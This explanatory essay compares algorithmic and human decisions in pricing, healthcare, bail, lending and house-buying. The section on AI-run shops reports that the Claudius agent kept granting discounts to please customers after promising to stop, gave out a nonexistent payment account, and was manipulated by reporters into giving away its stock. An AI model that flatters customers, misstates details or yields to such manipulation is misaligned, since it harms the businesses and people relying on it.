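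Another possible explanation is that owners resented losing control of their cars. In a survey after the trial, which 31 per cent of the affected owners answered, 78 per cent of those under full control preferred setting their own prices, compared with 48 per cent under partial control. Filippas and colleagues reasoned that resentment should be stronger among owners used to the old system, but found that newer owners reacted much like the rest. This was true under full control, but under partial control exits rose by 8.8 points among newer owners and by 15 points overall, so resentment may explain some of the departures.

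### When a platform should set prices

*Decentralized Pricing* explains why a platform can't easily learn its providers' costs. These costs include what providers could have earned or enjoyed by doing something else, and they vary widely. A platform deals with many providers, often briefly, so finding out each one's costs would be too expensive.

An invented example shows what follows for pricing. Suppose that renters book a car for 100 − 10*p* hours a month at a price of *p* dollars an hour, and that the platform takes a fifth of the revenue. Revenue is highest at $5, whoever owns the car. An owner whose costs are *c* dollars an hour makes a monthly profit of

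(0.8*p* − *c*) × (100 − 10*p*),

which is highest when *p* is 5 + 0.625*c*. The higher her costs, the further her best price is from the platform's.

| Owner's cost per hour | Owner's best price | Profit at her best price | Profit at the platform's $5 | Profit if she can add up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.00 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| $2 | $6.25 | $112.50 | $100 | $112.50 |
| $4 | $7.50 | $50 | $0 | $42 |

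At $5 each, the three cars bring in $750. If the owners can add up to 30 per cent, the total falls to $712, and if they choose freely, it falls to $672. Full control brings in the most, but the third owner gains nothing by taking part, and if she leaves, the total drops to $500. The example assumes that owners find their best prices, which is generous, since most owners on the real platform hardly ever changed theirs.

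It also leaves out competition, which can favour central pricing. *Pricing Control and Regulation on Online Service Platforms* models a trade-off between managing competition and matching prices to providers' costs. Providers who set their own prices may undercut one another until prices are too low, or compete so little that prices are too high. A platform can prevent both by setting prices itself, but it doesn't know each provider's costs. If the platform earns a simple commission, either central pricing or provider pricing can be better, depending on market conditions.

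The paper also describes a way to avoid the choice. The platform can let providers set prices and change its fee to an affine one, which is a fixed amount plus a part that rises in proportion to the posted price or the number of customers served. This fee changes what a provider gains by raising or lowering her price, so the platform can correct for too much or too little competition while she still allows for her own costs. In the model, the platform loses nothing by giving up control of prices in this way, but a real platform would have to find the right fee, which is easier if it already understands demand well.

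### From the experiment to the whole market

The rental trial probably overstated how much revenue central pricing would bring in, because the cars competed with one another. A renter comparing cars on a map may choose one that the software has made cheaper over one whose owner set the price. The software-priced car then gains a booking and the owner-priced car loses one, so the same renter counts twice in the comparison.

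This interference can even make a bad policy look good. Suppose ten cars each get ten bookings at $50, for a total of $5,000. In an experiment, software cuts the price of two of them to $40. Those two get 15 bookings each, and the other eight get nine each. The cheaper cars earn $600 each and the rest earn $450, so the price cut appears to raise revenue per car by a third, even though total revenue has fallen to $4,800.

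The platform's later rollout partly guards against that mistake. After the trial, the platform introduced central prices with the slider for every owner, and Filippas and colleagues compared the change in rentals with the change over the same weeks a year earlier. They estimate that hours rented rose by 27 to 53 per cent and revenue by 11.8 to 19.5 per cent, depending on how many weeks are included. The revenue gain was well under half of the 51.4 per cent in the experiment, and the lowest estimate could be due to chance. Something else might also have differed between the two years, although the market had followed a similar course in both until the trial began.

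Nobody has a comparable estimate for full central control, because the platform never introduced it across the market. The rollout estimates also cover only revenue and hours, so the experiment remains the best evidence on exits. Owners kept using the slider, and over the next fifteen months their prices averaged 3 to 6 per cent above the platform's. The gap widened by about two points in the ninth month, which the researchers could not explain. Under full control, a change in owners' costs at that point could have shown up only as more cancellations and exits.

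Filippas and colleagues published the study in *Management Science* in 2023, and its abstract describes the same pattern of higher revenue, higher costs and a much milder reaction when owners had partial control. The study covers only one platform and one pricing system. That system lowered prices, and owners might have objected less to one that raised them.

### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

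Unlike the car owners, patients whom an American hospital ranked by algorithm did not know that something had changed and could not leave. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that helped choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospital wanted the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent were automatically considered for the programme.

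The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting equally sick patients regardless of race would have raised Black patients' share of those above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

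The hospital's records included the patients' diagnoses, so missing information was not the main problem. When the researchers and the software's developer changed the prediction target to a combination of health and cost, the bias they measured fell by 84 per cent. The rental platform could not have fixed its software as simply, because it had no record of owners' costs to include in a new objective.

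New York's insurance and health departments wrote to the developer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, soon after the study appeared. The federal health department took until 2024 to issue a rule that bans discrimination through software used in patient care. The rule also requires health-care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital that checked only its tools' inputs could still overlook an algorithm like the one in the 2019 case, which did not use race as an input.

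### Shops run by language models

The rental system produced only a price, and the health system only a score. Since 2025 the AI evaluation company Andon Labs has given language models much wider authority by letting them run small businesses. In the first trial, described in *Anthropic's Project Vend*, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the physical work. It was told to make a profit, but it lost money.

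Claudius's written goal was right, but part of its loss came from goals that nobody had written down. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please. Claudius offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The supermarket chain in the earlier example could fix its ordering software by rewriting the objective, but that would not have been enough for Claudius, because its behaviour also depended on the unwritten goals.

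Claudius lacked information too. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without finding out what they cost, and sold many of them at a loss. A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in 2026 is a clearer example of missing local information. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of how its AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, which anyone who had stood in the kitchen would have known. Mona then suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

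Other mistakes were failures of ability, which a better objective or more sales data would not have fixed. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It continued to charge $3 for Coke Zero after a customer told it that the same drink was free in the refrigerator next to it. For a while it told people to pay into an account that did not exist, and it once promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

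### Have the shops improved?

*Anthropic's Project Vend (2025)* reports that the office shop run by Claudius did better in a second phase. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and Claudius was instructed to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic considers these compulsory checks among the most effective changes, but it changed the model, tools and procedures together, so it can't tell how much each contributed. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even with the old model.

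Putting a second AI in charge helped much less. The new chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, was supposed to impose discipline on Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans such deals.

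*Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested the vending machine were still able to manipulate it into giving away its whole inventory, according to *Slashdot's A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store (2026)*. Ordinary customers may not try as hard, but a shop open to the public can't keep out those who do.

Andon Labs then gave its agents the harder job of running a shop. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* describes Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026 with an AI manager called Luna, a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. Luna hired the staff but failed to schedule them, and the shop closed for three days. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them as merchandise. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that a visitor in April found empty front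 windows, no price tags and many candles.

The shop lost $13,000 within its first month. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, with little sign of improvement. Rent of $7,500 a month would account for about $30,000 of that. Many new shops lose money at first, and there was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison, so the loss alone doesn't show that Luna did worse than a person would have. Luna's mistakes are better evidence. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries".

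The café in Stockholm may have started better. PYMNTS's headline, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), is much more favourable than the story of the eggs. But a busy opening is weak evidence of lasting profit when people are drawn to the café because an AI runs it.

Luna eventually became stricter. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna had written a lateness policy but forgotten it, and acted only after a reminder. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the *New York Times* that she has to "boss the boss" more than in a normal job because Luna forgets things.

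## Do human overrides add knowledge or error?

The staff at the Stockholm café knew something useful when they warned their AI manager that eggs would probably explode in the oven. Most corrections are harder to judge. Some car owners who raised the platform's price may have known what their cars cost to run, while others may have been guessing. If local people have useful knowledge and act on it, decisions should turn out better when they can override the software than when they can't.

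The cleanest way to test human overrides is to let people propose them as usual, then carry out some and block others at random. Since only chance separates the two groups, a clear difference in profit must come from the overrides. A car-parts retailer and the fashion retailer Zalando have both run such experiments.

### Car parts that the software wanted to remove

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software flagged parts to remove from particular shops, because unsold stock costs money to hold. The merchants who managed the range could override the software and keep a part. For each of about 4,400 parts, the company followed the software in a random 15 per cent of the shops and the merchant in the rest.

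The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products in their growth stage, when demand is still rising. Demand for a part may be rising, for example, because the cars that use it are only now old enough to need repairs. Software that relies on past sales is likely to underestimate demand for such a part, but a merchant who knows the trade may anticipate the rise.

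Good overrides were valuable but uncommon. In one robustness check, the retailer lost about three times as much, on average, by removing a growing part on the software's advice as it gained by removing a mature or declining one. Since the overrides lost money overall, growing parts can have made up only about a tenth of the cases. The retailer could have kept most of the benefit by letting merchants override the software only on growing parts.

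### Zalando's two experiments

Zalando's pricing algorithm chooses a discount of up to 70 per cent for each product in each country, aiming for the highest profit that meets a revenue target. Category managers can override it with a deeper discount. They are fashion specialists who may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. However, an average category contains about 39,000 products, and managers always propose the same discount for every country, although demand differs.

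In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) first tested the overrides that looked least promising. They identified these using a measure Zalando already had, the difference between the profit margins predicted at the algorithm's price and at the manager's. Zalando can predict both because its software forecasts weekly demand for every product at 15 discount levels.

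Suppose a coat costs the company €40. The software predicts sales of ten coats at the algorithm's price of €80, for a profit of €400, and sixteen at the manager's price of €60, for a profit of €320. That override ranks low because its predicted profit is €80 lower. Some overrides rank high, even though the algorithm is supposed to have found the best price already, because a manager's discount can exceed the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum weekly price change.

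The first experiment covered about 32,900 products in 12 countries for 15 days and used only the lower-ranked half of the overrides. The second covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group. The table shows the effect of blocking overrides on the products that managers wanted to discount.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
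|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | +14% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

Blocking the higher-ranked overrides cost Zalando about a third of its profit on those products, so the managers were improving results there. Across all products, including the large majority that no manager had touched, revenue fell by 3.7 per cent and profit by 3.6 per cent, but both changes could be due to chance.

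The two estimates for the lower-ranked half are far apart. The 237 per cent figure is so large partly because some of these products would have lost money at the managers' prices, so the base for comparison is small. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. Two weeks may also be too short to judge a discount meant to clear stock before the end of a season.

The ranking could be misleading because it comes from the same forecast that the manager is trying to correct. If she knows about a trend that the forecast has missed, her override will look worse than it is. The experiments suggest that this didn't happen often enough to spoil the ranking. Huelden and colleagues think that a manager's judgement makes it safe to go beyond the algorithm's limits when the forecast agrees with her. But Zalando might have got some of the profit from the good overrides by loosening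 the limits in those cases without asking anyone, which neither experiment tested.

### Why managers override good advice

Zara, another fashion retailer, built software to recommend clearance prices. In a 2008 pilot it raised revenue by almost 6 per cent, but when Zara introduced it widely in 2010, managers often ignored its recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) uses data from seven clearance sales to examine why.

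The managers' goal was revenue, but they paid more attention to how fast the stock was selling, as they had under the old method. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers were 2.3 per cent more likely to depart from the recommended price for each extra week the stock was expected to last. Each additional price a manager had to set raised the likelihood by 6.8 per cent, although managers with more prices to set presumably had less time to think about each one. Franchise managers tended, if anything, to accept more recommendations when they were busy.

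Neither habit looks like the use of local knowledge. Zara then showed managers the revenue figure that the software was designed to maximise, but this made no significant difference. When Zara added a reference point that made the figure easier to interpret, the share of recommendations that franchise managers accepted rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4 per cent, and revenue also rose. So a company can reduce some overrides by helping people understand what the software is for, without taking away their right to override.

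### Hiring against a test

Employers usually can't compare outcomes with and without an override, as the retailers could, because they never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of all hires left within about a hundred days, after several weeks of paid training, so the firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed.

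The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Among those who had left by the end of the study, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, who had stayed 18 days longer than reds. Managers could still hire anyone they liked. For each person a manager hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who was not hired. They calculated the exception rate by dividing the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and number of hires. Suppose a manager has four greens and two yellows for two jobs, and hires one of each. Her yellow hire passes over three greens, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made eight, so her exception rate is 3/8.

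The average exception rate was 22 per cent. Among 445 managers, those whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time, after allowing for location and the mix of applicants. The test also did less good where managers often went against it. Introducing it lengthened stays by about 26 per cent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

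The study was observational, and its data did not record job offers. A manager who hired a yellow after every green had declined an offer would therefore wrongly appear to have made exceptions. To address this, Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants who were passed over at first but started work in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow did, but that estimate was imprecise.

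### Selective labels

The comparison with passed-over applicants works only for those who were eventually hired. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the data record an outcome only when the decision-maker made one particular choice. The problem is especially serious in bail decisions, where a judge decides whether a defendant must wait for trial in jail. A jailed defendant can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so nobody can observe whether they would have done so if released.

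Suppose a hundred defendants have the same risk score. A judge releases 80 of them, and 8 commit an offence. If she detained the other 20 because she noticed warning signs, perhaps 10 of them would have offended, and releasing everybody would have led to 18 offences. If she chose them at random, only about 2 would have offended, making 10 in total. Her records are the same in both cases. A researcher who assumes that the detained defendants would have behaved like the released ones is also assuming that the judge knows nothing beyond the score.

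*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared an algorithm with bail judges. Outcomes are known only for defendants who were released, so the researchers made use of differences in leniency between judges. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would detain. The researchers took the defendants released by lenient judges, let the algorithm pick which of them to detain until it was as strict as the strict judges, and compared the crime that remained. The algorithm did substantially better than the judges.

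Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges who can see an algorithm's advice improve on it. They used 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges received a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, based on a risk score. The 62 judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

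The court's rota gave judges cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, so Angelova and colleagues could extend the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent and estimate how much misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, there would be if all defendants went free. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk score to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at any release rate. They could then compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so leniency by itself didn't count as a mistake.

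About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent (plus or minus 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This is because the defendants whom the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent for all defendants. Since the judges released 83 per cent, those who stayed in jail would have had a rate of only about 9 per cent if released. This rough figure suggests that the judges often detained the wrong people. Some defendants stayed in jail because they couldn't pay bail, and that may have had more to do with their income than with the danger they posed.

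The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so this was not just luck.

### Telling knowledge from noise

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To find out what they were doing differently, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts available to the original algorithm. Such a copy follows a judge's usual approach but lacks her private information and her inconsistency. A judge who outperforms her copy must be using relevant information that the copy lacks, while one who does worse is adding mostly noise.

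The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, while the rest did worse than it. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the rest gave more to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also relied too much on facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail unconnected, low-risk defendants.

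The same approach can help a business even when it has no model that outperforms its own staff. Huelden and colleagues cite work by Yael Karlinsky-Shichor and Oded Netzer, who built automated versions of salespeople from the prices they had set in the past. In a field experiment, recommendations from these automated versions raised profits.

The bail study is a weaker test of what someone learns by meeting people. The judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted less than five minutes. Most of their private information came from parts of the report that the algorithm didn't use. A loan officer who spends half an hour with a borrower has more opportunity to learn something from the meeting.

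### What the score leaves out

An override can also look like a mistake because the researcher's measure leaves out a result the human cared about, a problem known as omitted payoffs. A judge might accept a somewhat higher risk of a missed court date so that a defendant can keep a job, or be stricter with someone who might turn violent. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore looked separately at violent crime and racial disparities to check whether their algorithm's advantage came from doing worse on other goals.

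Angelova and colleagues had an easier case because the law in their city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They still tested other aims. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. About a third of judges treated White and non-White defendants more equally than the algorithm did, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so concern for fairness doesn't explain the poor results of the rest.

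Judges may have private aims too, such as avoiding blame. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They soon went back to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation not only informs a decision but also changes its consequences for the judge, who may, for example, expect less criticism if a release recommended by the algorithm goes wrong. People who rarely override recommendations may therefore be protecting themselves rather than agreeing with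 them.

Goals that a model leaves out matter in business as well. Hoffman and colleagues tested whether managers were hiring applicants rated yellow who would leave sooner but work faster. They found no sign of this in data on output per hour, which covered about a quarter of the hires. In lending, though, people do seem to have pursued a goal that the model left out.

### Loans

Suppliers often lend to business customers by letting them pay later. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that used a credit-scoring company's software to decide how much credit to give. A random half received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended amount using their own expertise. These suppliers moved credit between customers without lending more in total, making many small cuts and fewer large increases.

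Suppliers given discretion through the slider ended up with better-paying customers than those without it. The improvement came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media page. For customers with either, discretion made no detectable difference. In 2019, a social media page apparently gave the model enough information to match the supplier's private knowledge.

When several suppliers were competing for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks, but their sales also grew more afterwards. Judged on credit risk alone, their decisions would have looked like mistakes. The suppliers may have been loosening credit to win more business, a trade-off that a model trained to predict late payment can't make. The study covered only a few months, so it can't show whether the extra sales were worth the risk.

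*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a much more capable system, used by a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The system analyses more than 20,000 variables, partly with language models and image recognition, and recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

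For each loan approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officer's terms with the estimated profit on the AI's terms. The officers' changes raised profit in 52 per cent of cases, but the losses from bad changes were larger than the gains from good ones, so on average the changes lowered profit by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent. Officers did better when their notes contained information that is hard to record on a form, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower was being sued. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and in the half-hour before dinner. Complexity and tiredness explained more of the variation than the officers' information did.

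Both measurement problems affect this result. The study includes only approved loans, so it doesn't count the cases where an officer rightly refused a bad borrower. And the company had brought loan officers back in 2023 because its AI was refusing so many applicants that the business couldn't grow. The AI had advised against 61 per cent of the loans that officers approved. If the company values growth, it may accept slightly less profit per loan.

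The officers' advantage may also shrink over time, because a language model can read whatever they type in their notes.

### Which cases and which people

Overrides helped most where the software had little information, as with car parts whose sales were still growing and firms with no public record. But a case can be difficult without being new, and software can handle some difficult cases better than people. *Rise of the Machines* (2024) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 per cent higher profits and 6.8 per cent lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. The algorithm's advantage came from risky and complex loans, where human performance dropped and the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. Loan officers in China also did worse on complex applications, even when they had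 an AI's recommendation.

Software is good at weighing the many recorded facts about a complex loan. A new product or an obscure firm has few recorded facts, and someone on the spot may know others. If a bank holiday coincides with rain, a promotion and a train strike, the manager opposite the station should probably leave the software's order alone, because the chain has dealt with each of these before. She should probably change the order for the school's sports day, a simple event that the software has no record of.

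Skill is harder to use as a guide. The best bail judges could beat the algorithm, but Angelova and colleagues couldn't reliably identify them, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise even with about 600 cases per judge on average. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict how well judges did. The only characteristic that did was a career in law enforcement, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. How often someone overrides isn't a reliable guide either. In the hiring study, managers who made more exceptions got worse results, so a limit on exceptions might have helped. Among the judges, how often they overrode the algorithm had no clear relationship with how well they did, so a limit would have restricted the best judges along with the worst.

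A supermarket chain would find it even harder to measure one manager's skill. Suppose a good manager's overrides add £5 to the day's profit on average, but profit varies by about £40 from day to day for other reasons. To distinguish the £5 from chance, the chain would have to carry out about 500 of her overrides and block another 500. If she proposes one a week, that would take nearly 20 years. If the chain tested one kind of override, such as ordering extra cold drinks for a local event, across all 400 shops, it would have enough cases in three weeks.

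People's skill may also depend on how a company asks them to use it. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University found in a field experiment that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This may be consistent with the evidence that most overrides do harm, because officers can question a recommendation without overriding it. An officer who has to look for a reason to disagree may notice when she doesn't have one. The supermarket chain might get a similar effect by asking its manager to type a reason whenever she changes an order.

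## What happens when conditions change

Zalando's experiments on overrides lasted about two weeks each, which is too short for conditions to change much. Software that beats a manager in such a trial may do worse than her a year later, and in the crate example modest drift was enough to reverse the comparison. Some changes have nothing to do with the software, as when the insurance company tells its staff to work from home. Others happen because people respond to what the software does. Replacing local decision-makers can also change how much anyone learns about local conditions, and the software may depend on that knowledge.

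### Zillow's house-price forecasts

The American property website Zillow ran a service called Zillow Offers, which made owners quick cash offers, renovated the houses and resold them, so it had to predict what each house would sell for three to six months later. Zillow (2021) announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close the service and cut its workforce by about a quarter.

Zillow had aimed to keep its average result within 2 per cent of break-even. On the earnings call that day, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the service had made 5.76 per cent in the second quarter of 2021 and that the company expected it to lose 5 to 7 per cent in the fourth. For a house at that year's average selling price of about $388,000, those figures mean a gain of $22,000 in the second quarter and a loss of $19,000 to $27,000 in the fourth. The gain was also a forecasting error, and Barton acknowledged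 that the company had misjudged prices in both directions.

Zillow's total loss on buying and selling houses in 2021 is a poor measure of how badly its forecasts failed. Its *10-K*, the annual filing for that year, gives a pre-tax loss of $881.5 million for this part of the company. Mistaken prices account directly for a little under half of that, a $407.9 million write-down on houses that Zillow had bought for more than it then expected to get for them. The business had also lost about $60,000 per house sold in 2020, compared with about $57,000 in 2021.

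Zillow couldn't renovate houses as fast as it was buying them, so it held them for longer and had to predict prices further ahead, which was harder. Its next forecast was also wrong. In November the company's figures pointed to inventory losses of at least $544 million for the year, about $136 million more than it eventually wrote down. Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) explains that houses had sold faster and on better terms than the company had projected.

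### A change in the market or better-informed sellers

Zillow emphasises unpredictable prices in its account, but a company that buys houses by algorithm can also lose money when prices don't change. Suppose an algorithm values every house on a street at $400,000. Half are worth $420,000, and the other half have damp cellars and are worth $380,000. The company offers $390,000 for each house. If all the owners are in a hurry to move, they all accept, and the company makes an average of $10,000 a house.

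If the whole market then falls by 8 per cent, the average house is worth $368,000 and the company loses $22,000 on it. Suppose instead that prices stay the same, but the owners are no longer in a hurry. Those with dry cellars refuse the offer, so the company buys only the damp houses and loses $10,000 on each, although its estimate of the average house is still right. Economists call this adverse selection. It happens here because the algorithm lacks local information that the owners have about their cellars.

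In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied Zillow and similar companies, known as iBuyers. Their examples of what an algorithm tends to miss include the view, the quality of a nearby park and a neighbour's neglected house. The iBuyers seemed aware of this problem. In the cities where they operated, they bought none of the quarter of houses that were hardest to price from recorded facts. Among the houses they did buy, they earned their lowest returns on those that were difficult to price.

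Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the housing market to see what would happen if houses sold much faster than usual. An iBuyer's main attraction is speed, and its offers were on average 3.6 per cent below what similar houses fetched. When a normal sale takes about 90 days, some owners of good houses will accept that discount. Hardly any do in a simulated market where a normal sale takes about 30 days. In that market, about 80 per cent of the houses that the iBuyer bought and its algorithm rated as good were of low quality.

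The real market had become nearly that fast. In June 2021 the typical house found a buyer within 30 days in 67 per cent of American metropolitan areas, compared with 5 per cent a year earlier. So a change in the market can move prices and also cause adverse selection by changing which owners want to sell to the company.

Nobody has measured how much of Zillow's loss came from each cause. Adverse selection can't explain the unexpectedly large profit in the second quarter, so prices across the market must have mattered. But losses on houses bought in the early-summer rush would have appeared in the autumn, when both problems could have contributed. Buchak and colleagues don't try to explain Zillow's decisions, and their house data end before 2021. They point out, though, that other iBuyers seem to have cut their purchases in late 2021 while Zillow kept expanding, which was a choice made by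 people.

Sending somebody to look at the cellar would reduce adverse selection, but it takes time. In the model, an iBuyer that values houses just as accurately but needs ten more days to complete a purchase keeps less than 1 per cent of the market, compared with about 5 per cent for the faster company. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5 per cent of a home's value can also attract so many owners of problem houses that an iBuyer's market share collapses.

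Local knowledge protects a buyer against better-informed sellers much more than against a change in the market. An estate agent who bought houses in her own town would have noticed the damp, but she probably wouldn't have predicted national house prices any better than Zillow did.

### Do decentralised firms cope better in a crisis?

Local knowledge may still help people respond to a downturn they couldn't predict. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, using the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In 2006, interviewers had asked plant managers in ten rich countries how much they could invest without permission, and who decided on new products, marketing and hiring. The researchers had sales figures for 1,330 of the managers' firms. They also used an American census survey of about 8,800 plants, which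 asked similar questions about 2005.

Both surveys describe firms before the crisis, so the crisis can't have caused the differences in who made decisions. Aghion and colleagues compared industries whose exports fell during the recession with industries whose exports didn't. In the industries that were hit, sales fell by 8.2 per cent a year in decentralised firms and by 11.8 per cent a year in centralised ones. At those rates, decentralised firms would lose a little over a fifth of their sales in three years, and centralised firms about 30 per cent. In the other industries there was almost no gap. Decentralised plants in America had a similar advantage, of 3.5 percentage points.

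In theory the result could have gone either way. A crisis may require closing a plant, and the plant's manager will be the person least willing to do it. But a crisis also makes it harder for headquarters to judge from the results whether a manager has decided well. Suppose a good decision earns a plant £10,000 more than a poor one, and luck moves its profit by up to £10,000 in either direction. About half the time, headquarters can then tell from the profit which decision the manager took. If luck moves profit by up to £40,000, it can tell only one time in eight.

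The evidence favours this second effect. Aghion and colleagues measured turbulence by how many products an industry's plants added or dropped. They found that decentralisation protected American plants in industries where a bad shock came with more product turnover. They found similar results when they measured turbulence by the volatility of share prices.

Firms had chosen how much to delegate, so some unmeasured quality could explain both their structure and their resilience. Aghion and colleagues checked for this by comparing plants within the same firm and by looking at earlier years, when decentralised firms had grown no faster than centralised ones. The results held up. But these were manufacturers, and people at headquarters made the central decisions, mostly without learned systems. The study shows that local authority was useful in a crisis, but not whether centralised firms would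 have done as well with a modern model at headquarters.

The advantage of decentralisation disappeared after about five years, and Aghion and colleagues expect firms in calmer conditions to do well with less of it. But a firm can't reorganise immediately when conditions become turbulent. In the slump of 1920–21, one senior manager at the chemical company DuPont wanted to appoint a "dictator", while another wanted to give authority to the heads of the product divisions. Managers argued for months while results got worse, and the company decentralised only in September 1921. The American factories that used predictive analytics most were in stable industries, where handing decisions to headquarters probably does the least harm. If one of those industries became turbulent, its factories might need local managers to make decisions they no longer had the authority to make.

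### When forecasts change what they forecast

Using a model can also make its training data out of date. Suppose the supermarket chain's records show few sandwich sales after six o'clock, so the software halves the price at six. Customers who used to buy at half past five start to wait. The records correctly described how people behaved under the old prices, which the software has now changed. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976, and it is now known as the Lucas critique. He warned that relationships in past data depend partly on the policies people were living under, so they may stop holding when a government relies on them to choose a new policy.

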